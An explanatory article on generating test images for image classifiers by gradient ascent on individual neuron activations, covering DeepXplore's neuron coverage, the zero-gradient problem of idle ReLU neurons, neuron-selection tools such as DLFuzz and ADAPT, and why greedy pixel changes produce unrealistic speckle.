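# Generating realistic test images that raise neuron activations by following the gradient

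## Neurons, input gradients and neuron coverage

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a category, such as "car" or "face". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to example images, so a tester has no hand-written rules to check for mistakes. The tester can instead use the network's arithmetic to build test images. The tester starts from a real photograph, the seed image, computes how each pixel affects one chosen unit inside the network, and changes the pixels so that the unit responds more strongly. Without further limits, this usually produces speckle that no camera would record, so much of the work goes into restricting the search to changes that could happen when someone takes the picture, such as dimmer light or dirt on the lens. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method as part of a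 tool for testing neural networks in the way software is tested, and most later work starts from its definitions.

### Neurons and activations

A neural network consists of layers of small computing units called neurons. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before it (pixel values, in the case of the first layer), multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the products together with a constant. The sum is the neuron's pre-activation. The neuron then applies a fixed function to the sum, its activation function, and passes on the result, its activation. The main activation function in image networks is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero:

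ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

For example, suppose a neuron has two input pixels, with weights 2 and −3, and a constant of 0.5. If the pixel values are 0.8 and 0.2, the pre-activation is 1.6 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.5. ReLU leaves positive values unchanged, so the activation is also 1.5. If the two pixel values are swapped, the pre-activation is −1.5, which ReLU turns into 0.

Testers usually classify each neuron as activated or not by picking a threshold t and checking whether the neuron's activation exceeds it. With ReLU and t = 0, a neuron counts as activated if its pre-activation is positive.

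### The input gradient

The input gradient of a neuron is the list of rates at which its output changes as each pixel changes, while the network's weights stay fixed. If f(θ, x) is the neuron's output, with θ standing for all the weights and x for the image, then the input gradient is

G = ∂f(θ, x) / ∂x

G has one entry for every pixel value, so it has the same shape as the image. For the two-pixel neuron above, at its first setting, G is (2, −3), so brightening the first pixel by 0.01 raises the activation by 0.02, and brightening the second by the same amount lowers it by 0.03. At the swapped setting, both rates are zero because a small change leaves the pre-activation negative. For a neuron deep in the network, software uses the chain rule of calculus to compute the rates for each layer in turn, from the neuron back to the pixels, and multiplies them together.

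Training also uses gradients, but it holds the image fixed and varies the weights, so the gradient describes how the network's error responds to each weight. In the two-pixel neuron, the output's rates of change with respect to the weights are the pixel values, 0.8 and 0.2, while its rates of change with respect to the pixels are the weights. A training step uses the gradient with respect to the weights to change the network. A test generator keeps the trained network fixed and changes the image by repeatedly taking small steps along the input gradient, a process called gradient ascent.

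Computing the input gradient requires access to the weights, so it is more useful to developers and auditors than to outsiders. It takes little compute, though. According to Pei and colleagues, training VGG-16, a well-known image classifier, can take up to seven days on one graphics card, while a prediction plus a gradient computation takes about 120 milliseconds per image on the same card.

### Why activate idle neurons

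The idea of trying to activate inactive neurons comes from software testing. Programmers measure code coverage, the share of a program's code that a set of tests runs, because a line that no test has run could contain an undetected bug. Pei and colleagues illustrate this with a program whose bug appears only when the input equals 0xdeadbeef. Random testing will almost never hit that value, since it is one of roughly 4.3 billion that fit in 32 bits. A coverage report would at least show which line had never run.

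Code coverage is useless for testing a neural network, because the same few lines of matrix arithmetic run for every image. Pei and colleagues checked fifteen networks, three for each of five datasets, and found that ten random inputs were enough to run 100% of the Python code in every case. The neurons that respond do vary from image to image, so they measured coverage by neurons instead of program statements. Like a statement, a neuron takes the results of earlier steps and passes on a new one. A network has no explicit branches, but a neuron whose output is zero contributes nothing to the layers after it, much like a statement the program skipped. On this view, a neuron that stays inactive through the whole test set represents learned behaviour that has not been tested.

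Their example for networks is a toy classifier that sorts images into cars and faces, with one neuron that responds to noses and another that responds to red. Suppose the network wrongly returns "car" when both are high. Ordinary test images include faces with ordinary noses and cars that are red, but hardly any clowns, so the error stays hidden. (Pei and colleagues note that real neurons do not always match a nameable feature like this.)

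The fault in this example requires both neurons to be high at once, but neuron coverage counts each neuron separately. An ordinary face covers the nose neuron and a red car covers the red neuron, so both count as tested even if no test image shows a clown. The example is therefore a good argument for seeking unusual combinations of activations, but a weaker one for counting activated neurons. Whether raising the count finds more faults in practice is an empirical question.

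### Spotting an error without a label

A newly generated image has no label, and the method was meant to avoid paying people to label thousands of them. Differential testing removes the need for labels by running several systems built for the same task on the same input and treating disagreement as a sign that at least one is wrong. Software engineers had long used it to test C compilers and similar programs. If one driving network steers left and two others steer right on the same road photograph, somebody should inspect the photograph, and this check doesn't require knowing the correct steering angle beforehand.

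*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes DAVE-2, a network trained at Nvidia to turn camera images directly into steering commands. One of the errors DeepXplore found was in a version of this network, which correctly steered left for one road image but steered right, into the guardrail, for a slightly darker copy.

Disagreement does not reveal which system is wrong, and a mistake that all the systems share goes undetected. Pei and colleagues thought shared mistakes were unlikely because developers mostly build and train their networks independently. That seems optimistic for their own experiments. Their three driving networks were variants of the DAVE-2 design, all trained on the same public driving dataset, so a gap in that data could easily lead all three to make the same mistake. Their three handwritten-digit classifiers also came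 from one family of designs.

The search can also fail when the systems are too similar. When the team compared two digit-recognition models whose training sets differed by one image out of 60,000, the search stopped after 1,000 steps without finding an image that the models classified differently.

### Neuron coverage

Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that at least one input in a test set activates. Write N for the set of neurons, T for the set of test inputs, and out(n, x) for the activation of neuron n on input x. Then

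NC(T) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x ∈ T}| / |N|

where the vertical bars mean "the number of elements in".

The formula printed in *DeepXplore* has "for all x" where this one has "for at least one x", and *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reprints it that way. This must be a mistake, because under the literal formula adding a test could never raise coverage and would often lower it. The text just above the formula in *DeepXplore* counts the unique neurons activated across all the tests, and a later passage explicitly states that one input is enough. MathWorks' *Neuron Coverage for Deep Learning Networks*, a software package based on DeepXplore, also requires only one observation in the test data.

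Here is a small case with five neurons and two images.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Image B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Activated by A or B at t = 0.5 | yes | yes | no | yes | no |

At t = 0.5, image A activates neurons 1 and 4, and image B activates neurons 1 and 2. Together they cover three of the five neurons, or 60%. (The misprinted formula would give 20%, since only neuron 1 exceeds the threshold on both images.) Lowering the threshold to 0 also covers neuron 3, which raises coverage to 80%. Neither image activates neuron 5 at either threshold, so a test generator would target it.

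### What counts as one neuron

The definition of neuron coverage requires a total number of neurons, which for image networks depends on what counts as a neuron. Most of the layers that process an image are convolutional. In such a layer, a small grid of weights, called the kernel, slides across the input and computes the same kind of weighted sum at every position. The results form a grid called a channel or feature map, and the layer has one channel for each kernel. A neuron can be either a whole channel or a single position in it, and papers do not always state which they mean.

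Pei and colleagues list 14,888 neurons for VGG-16. This figure matches a count of one neuron per channel, based on the layer sizes in Simonyan and Zisserman's *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014). The convolutional layers have 4,224 channels in total, and the fully connected layers at the end, where every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer, have 9,192 neurons. The remaining 1,472 are channels of pooling layers, which have no weights and only shrink the grids they receive. Counting the same way gives 16,168 for the larger VGG-19, which also matches the number in Pei and colleagues' table.

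Counting each position in a channel as a neuron gives many more neurons. The first convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 64 channels of 224 by 224 positions, according to the layer table in *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017), so that layer alone has 3.2 million neurons.

Published neuron counts for nominally the same network can differ widely. DeepXplore gives 1,560 neurons for DAVE-2, while Harel-Canada and colleagues give 82,669, about 53 times as many. The smaller count is the sum of 236 channels and 1,324 fully connected neurons. The larger count matches exactly if the input is 100 by 100 pixels, every position in each channel counts as a neuron, and the single steering output is included.

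The choice also changes which layers a coverage percentage mostly describes. Convolutional layers supply 15% of the neurons in the first count and 98% in the second, so the percentage mostly describes the end of the network under the first count and the beginning under the second. When Pei and colleagues report how quickly their tool reaches 100% coverage, they exclude fully connected layers from the image networks because some neurons in those layers were very hard to activate. For VGG-16, this removes 62% of the neurons by their own count.

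If a whole channel counts as one neuron, the tester has to reduce its grid of activations to a single number. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), whose tool DeepTest applies neuron coverage to driving networks, average the activations over all positions and compare the result with a threshold of 0.2. This can hide a strong local response. Suppose a channel of 3 by 3 positions has an activation of 0.9 in one corner, where the image shows a wheel, and 0 everywhere else. The average is 0.1, so the channel counts as idle, although a tester who treated each position as a neuron would record one activated neuron out of nine. A survey by Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, describes another rule, "filter coverage", which treats the channel as a group of neurons and requires more than half of them to be positive, so the channel in this example would fail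 that rule too.

### Scaling activations within a layer

Activations in one layer may run from 0 to 2 and in another from 0 to 200, so a single threshold for the whole network would be hard to exceed in the first and trivial in the second. The usual remedy is to rescale each layer's activations to the range from 0 to 1, separately for each input:

scaled activation = (activation − layer minimum) / (layer maximum − layer minimum)

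The threshold then applies to the scaled value, and a coverage figure means little without it. Pei and colleagues used 0.75 in their comparison with code coverage, where ten random images covered 1.5% of the neurons in VGG-16. Harel-Canada and colleagues ran their experiments at 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75. In their six-neuron example, coverage drops from 67% at a threshold of 0 to 17% at 0.75.

Scaling also makes whether a neuron counts as activated depend on the other neurons in its layer. Suppose the four neurons of a layer output 0, 1, 2 and 10. Their scaled values are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1, so at t = 0.5 only the last is activated. If the last output falls to 3 and the others stay the same, the scaled values become 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, and the third neuron now counts as activated although its own output has not changed. Unless all neurons in a layer have the same output, the strongest one always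 has a scaled value of 1, so even a nearly blank image activates at least one neuron in that layer.

DeepXplore has a small mismatch between its search, which raises a neuron's raw output, and its coverage measurement, which uses the scaled output where scaling applies. A change to the image can therefore raise the chosen neuron's raw output but leave its scaled output further from the threshold, if the strongest neuron in the layer rises faster.

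## Raising one neuron's activation by gradient ascent

To cover an idle neuron n, a tester starts from a seed image x and repeats a short loop. Here f_n(x) is the neuron's activation on the image, t is the activation threshold, and s is the step size, a positive number the tester chooses.

1. Compute the input gradient, ∂f_n(x) / ∂x.
2. Replace the image x with x + s · ∂f_n(x) / ∂x.
3. Run the network on the new image. If f_n(x) now exceeds t, stop. Otherwise return to step 1.

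The tester recomputes the gradient on each pass because the gradient describes the network's response only near the current image. After a few steps, other neurons may have switched on or off, which changes the gradient.

This basic loop can fail completely when the network uses ReLU. DeepXplore's algorithm differs from it in several ways, including its stopping rule.

### Activation maximisation

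Researchers first used the loop to find out what a neuron responds to. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) trace this to Erhan, Bengio and others, who in 2009 introduced the problem of activation maximisation, which is to find the image that makes a chosen neuron's activation as high as possible while the weights stay fixed. Hubel and Wiesel had asked a similar question about living cells in the 1950s. They showed a cat a series of images while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that responded strongly to edges at certain orientations. They had to try one image after another, whereas someone with access to an artificial network's weights can compute how to change the image to raise the activation.

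Activation maximisation usually starts from random pixels and follows the gradient until the activation reaches a chosen level or the steps run out. A tester only needs the activation to pass the threshold, and starts from a seed image because, unlike random noise, it has a correct answer to check the network's against. The altered image must stay close to the seed, because if it shows something else, a changed answer is no longer evidence of a fault.

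An image can stay close to a real photograph and still be unrealistic. Nguyen and colleagues point out that ascent from a real photograph easily produces an adversarial example, an image that differs only slightly from the original but receives an entirely different label, such as "ostrich" for a school bus. The network's label is wrong, but a camera might never take a picture that causes this mistake.

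### A neuron with four pixels

Consider a neuron that reads four pixels directly, with weights 3, −2, 2 and −1 and a constant of −2. The seed image has pixel values 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The pre-activation is

1.5 − 0.8 + 1.2 − 0.5 − 2 = −0.6

so the neuron is idle. The gradient of the pre-activation with respect to the pixels is just the list of weights. Adding s times the weights to the image raises the pre-activation by s × (3² + 2² + 2² + 1²) = 18s, and gaining 0.6 therefore takes a step size of 0.6 / 18 ≈ 0.0333.

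| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pre-activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed image | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| Change in one step | +0.1 | −0.067 | +0.067 | −0.033 | +0.6 |
| After one step | 0.6 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.467 | 0 |
| After two steps | 0.7 | 0.267 | 0.733 | 0.433 | 0.6 |

The first pixel changes most because it has the largest weight, and the second and fourth get darker because their weights are negative. After one step the neuron's activation is 0, which does not exceed even a threshold of 0. A second step of the same size raises it to 0.6, which exceeds a threshold of 0.5.

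This neuron's pre-activation can be at most 3, which it reaches when the pixels are 1, 0, 1 and 0, so no image can take it past a threshold of 3 or more. A neuron with four weights of 1 and a constant of −5 would never fire, and so could never be covered, because even an all-white image gives it a pre-activation of −1.

### Why an idle ReLU gives no direction

The example worked because it followed the gradient of the pre-activation. The basic loop follows the gradient of the activation, which is (0, 0, 0, 0) for this neuron at the seed image. As with the two-pixel neuron at its swapped setting, a small change to any pixel leaves the pre-activation negative and the output at 0. The loop would therefore never change the seed image, whatever the step size.

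This is awkward for a method meant to activate inactive neurons, and it comes from the shape of ReLU. The sigmoid, an older activation function that maps every number to a value between 0 and 1, has some slope everywhere. At an input of −0.6, its output is 0.35 and its slope is 0.23. But the slope shrinks quickly as the input falls, to about 0.00005 at −10, so in practice a very inactive sigmoid neuron can be almost as hard to activate.

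The simplest remedy is to follow the gradient of the pre-activation, as in the example. *Effective White-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Neuron-Selection Strategy* (Lee, Cha and colleagues, 2020) describes the quantity that its tool ADAPT maximizes as the neuron's output, but the printed formula is the weighted sum with no activation function applied, which is the pre-activation. With that formula, an idle neuron does have a gradient to follow. However, this removes only the target neuron's own ReLU, so if every neuron that feeds the target is also idle, the pre-activation is flat too. That is unlikely in a wide layer where many neurons are active on any given image.

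A tester who counts a whole channel as one neuron can use gradient ascent on the channel's average activation over all positions. The 3 by 3 channel that responds only to the wheel in one corner counts as idle under DeepTest's rule, but its average still has a gradient because the one active position does. Ascent can strengthen that response, though it would have to rise from 0.9 to more than 1.8 to cover the channel if the other positions stayed at 0. If all nine positions are at 0, the average has no gradient. With a threshold of 0, every channel that is idle on the current image has this problem. Averaging activations therefore helps only at thresholds above 0, while averaging pre-activations would help at any threshold.

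If the search has another goal besides activating the neuron, the tester can also rely on steps towards that goal, which may happen to raise the pre-activation above 0. The neuron's own gradient then takes effect. In the four-pixel example, raising only the first pixel by 0.25 would add 0.75 to the pre-activation and bring it to 0.15. This depends on luck, because those steps aren't chosen to activate the neuron and could just as easily lower its pre-activation.

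Pei and colleagues define f_n(x) as the neuron's output and compute its gradient using a TensorFlow feature that exposes the output of any neuron in the network. With this definition, a ReLU neuron that outputs zero on the current image contributes nothing to the gradient until the rest of the objective has changed the image. Some of the neurons that DeepXplore picks will not have this problem. The tool treats a neuron as idle if no test so far has activated it, and such a neuron may well respond a little to the next seed image.

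### DeepXplore's joint objective

DeepXplore searches for an image change that makes the networks under test disagree and raises an idle neuron's activation. Pei and colleagues combined these goals because high coverage alone may not produce many errors, and searching only for disagreement may keep finding the same underlying fault in slightly different images.

Suppose all the networks assign the seed image to class c. DeepXplore picks one of them, network j, at random and tries to change its answer while the others keep theirs. Write F_k(x)[c] for network k's confidence, between 0 and 1, that image x belongs to class c. The search then climbs

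obj(x) = Σ F_k(x)[c] − λ1 · F_j(x)[c] + λ2 · f_n(x)

where the sum runs over all the networks except j, and λ1 and λ2 are weights that the tester sets.

For example, suppose three networks have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 that an image shows a car, and the goal is to change the third network's answer. With λ1 = 1, λ2 = 0.1 and a neuron whose activation is 0, the objective is 0.9 + 0.8 − 0.95 + 0 = 0.75. If a step lowers the third network's confidence to 0.45, leaves the other two unchanged, and raises the neuron's activation to 0.6, the objective becomes 0.9 + 0.8 − 0.45 + 0.06 = 1.31. The fall in confidence accounts for 0.5 of the 0.56 gain, and the neuron's activation for only 0.06.

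At these weights, the search mostly follows the disagreement term, but the balance depends on the neuron. A confidence cannot exceed 1, while a ReLU activation has no upper limit, so with the same λ2 the neuron term could dominate in a layer whose activations reach the hundreds.

The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so each step combines the weighted gradients of the separate terms. If the neuron term would brighten a pixel and the confidence terms would darken it by the same amount, the pixel stays the same.

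### Algorithm 1

Pei and colleagues give the full procedure as their Algorithm 1. In words, it runs as follows.

1. Take the next seed image, going back to the start of the list after the last one. All the networks should agree on its class.
2. Pick one network at random as the one whose answer should change.
3. Pick at random a neuron that no generated test has activated yet, and compute the joint objective and its input gradient.
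4. Edit the gradient so that the step amounts to an allowed change, such as making the whole image darker.
5. Add s times the edited gradient to the image.
6. If the chosen network now disagrees with the others, save the image as a test and record which neurons it activates. Otherwise go back to step 3.
7. If coverage has reached the tester's target, stop. Otherwise go back to step 1.

Unlike the basic loop, DeepXplore's loop ends when the networks disagree, whether or not f_n(x) has passed t. DeepXplore can therefore save an image that does not activate the target neuron. It can also produce an intermediate image that activates the neuron without recording the activation, because it updates the coverage record only when it saves a test.

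Step 3 also sits inside the inner loop, and the accompanying text confirms that the algorithm chooses a neuron at each iteration. A search that takes twenty steps may therefore push on twenty different neurons once each, and a neuron that needs ten steps in the same direction will rarely get them. The neuron term seems to keep changing direction rather than steadily raising one neuron's activation. This may partly explain why switching it on raised coverage by little more than one percentage point in a test on handwritten digits.

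### What the four settings do

A larger λ1 gives more weight to lowering the chosen network's confidence, relative to keeping the other networks confident. Pei and colleagues timed how long DeepXplore took to find its first disagreement with λ1 at 0.5, 1, 2 and 3. A value of 3 was fastest for handwritten digits (0.17 seconds, compared with 0.28 at 0.5) but slowest for ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs, where 2 was fastest.

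A larger λ2 gives more weight to raising the idle neuron's activation. In the same kind of timing test, 0.5 was the fastest value for all five datasets, and the authors describe it as generally optimal. But it was also the smallest value in the comparison, and the times rose with every increase in λ2, so a smaller value might have been faster still. This would be unsurprising, because the test measured only the time to the first disagreement and ignored how many neurons were covered. For their main runs on images, the authors used 0.1.

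The step size s had an uneven effect. The times below are in seconds, averaged over ten runs.

| | s = 0.01 | s = 0.1 | s = 1 | s = 10 | s = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| ImageNet photographs | 9.3 | 4.78 | 1.7 | 1.06 | 6.66 |
| Road images | 0.51 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

On ImageNet, very small and very large gradient steps both wasted time. On road images, the step size hardly mattered. A tester with a new network would have to try a few values.

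The threshold t determines which neurons still count as idle, and so which ones the search may pick, but it does not appear in the objective. Raising t leaves more neurons to cover and makes each one harder to cover. The main runs used t = 0.

### Stalling and overshooting

Even with a usable gradient, ascent can stop before the activation reaches the threshold. For a neuron deep in a network, the activation has many local maxima as a function of the pixels, and a loop that starts from the seed image may stop at one that is too low.

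Limits on the change to the image can also stop it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *RobOT*, a tool that generates test images for retraining networks, measure how much further a search could still climb. They apply the measure to the network's loss, a number that grows as its answer gets worse, which often rises at first along the gradient and then levels off. The arithmetic works for a neuron as well. If no pixel may differ from the seed by more than ε, the remaining gain, judged by the current gradient g, is

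ε · (sum of the absolute values in g) − (change made so far) · g

where the last product multiplies the change in each pixel by that pixel's entry in g and adds up the results. For the four-pixel neuron, with g equal to the weights and ε = 0.1, the first part is 0.1 × 8 = 0.8. The first step in the table has already used 0.6 of it, so the pre-activation can rise only from 0 to 0.2. If the threshold is 0.5, no permitted change will reach it.

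A remaining gain of zero normally means that the search has gone as far as it can, but the formula gives zero wherever the gradient is zero. This includes the flat part of an inactive ReLU, where the ascent has not begun. When the search stalls, a tester needs to check the pre-activation to tell these cases apart.

Steps that are too long can overshoot the peak. For example, a neuron deeper in a network might have activation 1 − |b − 0.5|, where b is the brightness of a single pixel, so that it peaks at medium grey. (Two ReLU neurons in the previous layer are enough to produce this shape.) The slope is +1 below 0.5 and −1 above it. Starting at b = 0.35 with s = 0.2, the search steps to 0.55, then back to 0.35, and repeats this indefinitely. The activation alternates between 0.85 and 0.95 and never reaches a threshold of 0.97. With s = 0.05, the search reaches b = 0.5 and an activation of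 1 in three steps. Pei and colleagues mention this kind of oscillation as the risk of a large s, and the slow ImageNet runs at s = 100 are consistent with it.

Gradient ascent can also raise a neuron's activation without increasing coverage. Nguyen and colleagues report that raising one neuron often raises others in the same layer, sometimes to higher values than the target. For example, an image that strongly activates the output for "hartebeest", an African antelope, is likely to activate the output for "impala" as well. When activations are scaled by layer, a more active neuron can keep the target below the coverage threshold. Nguyen and colleagues suggest increasing the target's share of the layer instead, calculated as exp(a_i) / Σ exp(a_j), where a_i is the target's activation and the sum runs over the whole layer. This share grows only if the target's activation rises relative to those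 of the other neurons.

### Choosing which neurons to raise

DeepXplore picks its idle neurons at random. Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *DLFuzz*, tried to choose them more deliberately. Their tool, also called DLFuzz, needs only one network, because it compares the network's answer for the altered image with its answer for the seed. It climbs the network's confidence in the four closest rival classes, minus its confidence in the original class, plus a weighted sum of the activations of ten selected neurons. It can select them by any of four rules, alone or in combination:

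- neurons that past tests have activated often
- neurons that past tests have activated rarely
- neurons with the largest weights, which may have more influence on the rest of the network
- neurons whose output is close to the threshold, which should be easier to push across it

All four rules produced more coverage than DeepXplore on the two networks where Guo and colleagues compared them. The rules differed little from one another, but the first did slightly better and became the default. It picks neurons that tests activate often, even though these are already covered and raising them further adds nothing to the count. Guo and colleagues hoped that pushing such neurons would set off unusual behaviour elsewhere and so activate new ones. The zero-gradient problem may be another reason for the result, because a neuron that is often active usually has a gradient to follow, while a rarely active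 ReLU neuron often has none.

Selecting neurons also takes time. On ResNet50, a photograph classifier, DLFuzz had to track 94,056 neurons and needed 16.7 seconds per successful image, compared with 10.5 seconds for DeepXplore. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to this selection.

The near tie between the four rules does not seem to hold more widely. Lee and colleagues found that DLFuzz did well on LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, but worse than naive random selection on ResNet-50. In both tests, a neuron counted as covered only if its output was among the k highest in its layer for some input, which is a stricter measure than neuron coverage. The researchers concluded that no fixed rule works for every network, and built ADAPT to learn a rule during testing.

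ADAPT describes each neuron by 29 yes-or-no features, such as whether it lies in the first quarter of the layers, whether its weights are in the top tenth, and whether any test has activated it. A selection rule assigns a number to each feature. A neuron's score is the sum of the numbers for the features it has, and ADAPT tries to raise the activations of the ten neurons with the highest scores. A rule with a positive number for "never activated" and zeros elsewhere would favour the same neurons as DeepXplore. Adding a negative number for "in the first quarter of the layers" would shift the focus to never-activated neurons in later layers.

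The tool starts with random rules, runs the ascent loop with each, and records which neurons each rule covers. It then looks for the smallest group of rules that together cover the most neurons, adds the best individual rules if that group is too small, and combines their numbers into new rules for the next round. To save time, it uses each gradient for three steps, so the second and third steps may follow a slightly outdated direction.

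Lee and colleagues report that, across four networks and two coverage measures, ADAPT was on average three times as effective at increasing coverage as the five techniques they compared it with. ADAPT keeps whichever rules cover the most neurons, so it should do well in this comparison. The ResNet-50 result is perhaps more useful to someone choosing a tool, because it means a plausible fixed rule can do worse than picking neurons at random.

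## Why the steepest change is not a realistic transformation

Choosing a better neuron does not make the images more realistic, because each step still follows the input gradient. In the four-pixel example, one step brightened two pixels and darkened the other two, which a change in lighting would not do. This unconstrained step, called the greedy change, raises the activation more than any other small change of the same length. "Realistic" can mean several things, and the problem with the greedy change depends on which one is meant.

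### Four meanings of "realistic"

Pei and colleagues want generated images to be "physically producible by a camera". That is one of four properties that people may have in mind:

- **Producible:** a camera could have produced the image.
- **Valid:** the image is recognisable as the kind of input the network is meant to handle.
- **Label-preserving:** the correct answer is still that of the seed image.
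- **Close:** the image differs little from the seed image.

They often go together, but they come apart in cases like these:

| | Producible | Valid | Label-preserving | Close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph with an invisible noise pattern | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Night-time version of a daytime road scene | yes | if the network is meant for night driving | yes | no |
| Digit 7 altered until it reads as a 1 | yes | yes | no | often |
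| All-black frame | yes | no | no label applies | no |

Camera sensors add noise, so a sensor could in principle produce the noise pattern, but this is extremely unlikely. The pattern brightens or darkens each pixel value according to the sign of its entry in the gradient. If sensor noise is equally likely to push each value up or down, the chance of matching every sign in an image with 150,528 values is one in 2 to the power of 150,528.

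In the night scene, by contrast, nearly every pixel changes a lot, yet the road still bends the same way, so the correct steering direction is the same. A tester would want this image, but a limit on how much the pixels can change would exclude it.

The altered 7 is a good picture of a 1, so the image is producible. But no change of light or dirt on the scanner would turn that 7 into a 1, so the change is not a realistic transformation. The harm depends on how the tool detects errors. DLFuzz would report a fault when the network correctly switches from 7 to 1, because it checks against the answer for the seed. DeepXplore avoids this false alarm because it compares networks on the same altered image.

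A camera produces an all-black frame when someone leaves the lens cap on. A classifier still has to return a category, and if three classifiers return three different ones, we learn nothing about cars or faces from their disagreement. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) assigns images like this to a separate "garbage class" for inputs that people can't label.

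The greedy change can fail on any of the four properties if the search takes enough steps. It fails on the first almost immediately.

### How much gain uniform brightening gives up

Write g for the input gradient, with one entry for each of the d pixel values, and c for a small change to the image. The change raises the neuron's output by approximately

g · c = g₁c₁ + g₂c₂ + … + g_d c_d

The first-order gain is the increase in activation estimated from the current gradient, g. For a change c to the image, it equals ‖g‖ · ‖c‖ times the cosine of the angle between g and c, where ‖c‖, the length of c, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the length of c is fixed, the gain is largest when c points the same way as g, because the cosine is then 1. Each pixel then changes in proportion to its own entry in g, regardless of how its neighbours change.

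Light affects many pixels together. The simplest model of a change in light, and the one DeepXplore uses, adds the same amount to every pixel value. If this change has length r, each value changes by r / √d, and the first-order gain is r / √d times the sum of the entries in g. The greedy change of the same length gains r · ‖g‖. Uniform brightening therefore earns the following share of the greedy gain:

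share = |sum of g| / (√d · ‖g‖)

The absolute value is there because a tester can darken the image instead if the sum is negative.

In the four-pixel example, g is (3, −2, 2, −1). Its entries add up to 2, √d is 2 and ‖g‖ is √18 ≈ 4.243, so the share is 2 / (2 × 4.243) ≈ 0.24. Raising the pre-activation from −0.6 to 0 takes a greedy change of length 0.14, whereas uniform brightening has to add 0.3 to every pixel, a change of length 0.6.

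Uniform brightening also stops raising the pre-activation sooner. Adding 0.4 to every pixel turns the third one white and brings the pre-activation to 0.2. Further brightening changes only the other three pixels, whose weights add up to zero, so the pre-activation stays at 0.2 and later falls as more pixels reach white. Uniform brightening therefore can't take this neuron past a threshold of 0.5, as two greedy steps did. If a tester allows only realistic changes, some neurons will stay inactive on some seed images.

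The share ranges from 0 to 1. It is 1 when all the entries in g are equal, in which case the greedy change is itself uniform brightening. It is 0 when the entries add up to zero. This happens for a neuron that detects an edge by subtracting one pixel from its neighbour, because brightening both pixels by the same amount does not change its activation.

For images of ordinary size, the share could be tiny. A 224 by 224 image with three colour values per pixel has d = 150,528. If the entries of g were independent, with mean zero and equal spread, the share would average about √(2/π) / √d, or 0.002. Uniform brightening would then need a change about 500 times as long as one along the gradient to get the same first-order gain. For a 28 by 28 digit image, the same formula gives a share of about 0.03.

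These figures only illustrate how the number of pixels matters. The entries of a real gradient are correlated, since a neuron that responds to a wheel depends on many neighbouring pixels in related ways. The share for a real network and image could therefore be well above 0.002. A tester can calculate it by adding up the gradient's entries and dividing as above.

### Where the speckle comes from

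Some of the correlation in real gradients makes matters worse. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, analysed gradients by spatial frequency, which describes how rapidly a pattern alternates across the image. A checkerboard of single pixels has the highest frequency, and a uniform change has frequency zero. (The square of the brightening share is the fraction of the gradient's squared length at frequency zero, when all colours change together. In the four-pixel example it is 1/18.)

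Muzellec and colleagues found a clear checkerboard pattern in the gradients of ResNet50 and traced much of it to max-pooling. A max-pooling layer shrinks a grid by keeping only the largest number in each small block. If the first of four numbers in a block is the largest, a small change to it passes through in full and small changes to the others have no effect, so the block's gradient is (1, 0, 0, 0). If the layer averaged the block instead, the gradient would be (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). Changing all four numbers equally raises the max-pooling output by half as much as the steepest change of the same Euclidean length, but with averaging, the uniform change is itself the steepest.

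An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar rise in high frequencies at each max-pooling layer, which suggests that much of the pattern comes from the network's design rather than its training. Results for two other designs, ConvNeXt and ViT, were consistent with those for ResNet50. These results are for gradients of the networks' predictions, but a deep neuron's gradient passes back through the same kinds of layers.

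Strided convolutions, in which the kernel moves more than one position at a time, have a similar effect. For example, if a kernel three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time, every second pixel falls under two kernel positions and the rest under only one. The gradient then tends to alternate between larger and smaller entries even if the image is smooth.

The pattern builds up over many steps. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) tried plain activation maximisation from random noise and got images dominated by high-frequency patterns that made the neurons fire but "don't occur in real life". Carefully tuning the step size did not remove these patterns. If the search ran long enough, some of what the neuron genuinely detects tended to appear beneath the noise. Olah and colleagues thought pooling and strides were an important part of the cause but said they did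 not fully understand it. Nguyen and colleagues show one such image, which a classifier labels "bell pepper" but in which a person sees nothing recognisable.

Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) still encountered this problem in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, where they applied the technique to units inside Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. They changed the generator's compressed form of the image instead of the pixels. In their tuning runs, every search that began without a plausible image collapsed into high-frequency noise. Some units gave poor results even with a plausible starting image. The search raised one unit's activation to 11.7, compared with a normal range of 2.5 to 3.5, but the resulting images were noise at two of the three stages of generation they examined.

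A very high activation doesn't show that an image is meaningful. Starting from a seed image only keeps the photograph visible under the speckle. If the speckle raises an idle neuron's activation above the threshold, the neuron counts as tested in the coverage record. The tester then knows that some grid of numbers activates the neuron, but not what the neuron does when a real scene activates it.

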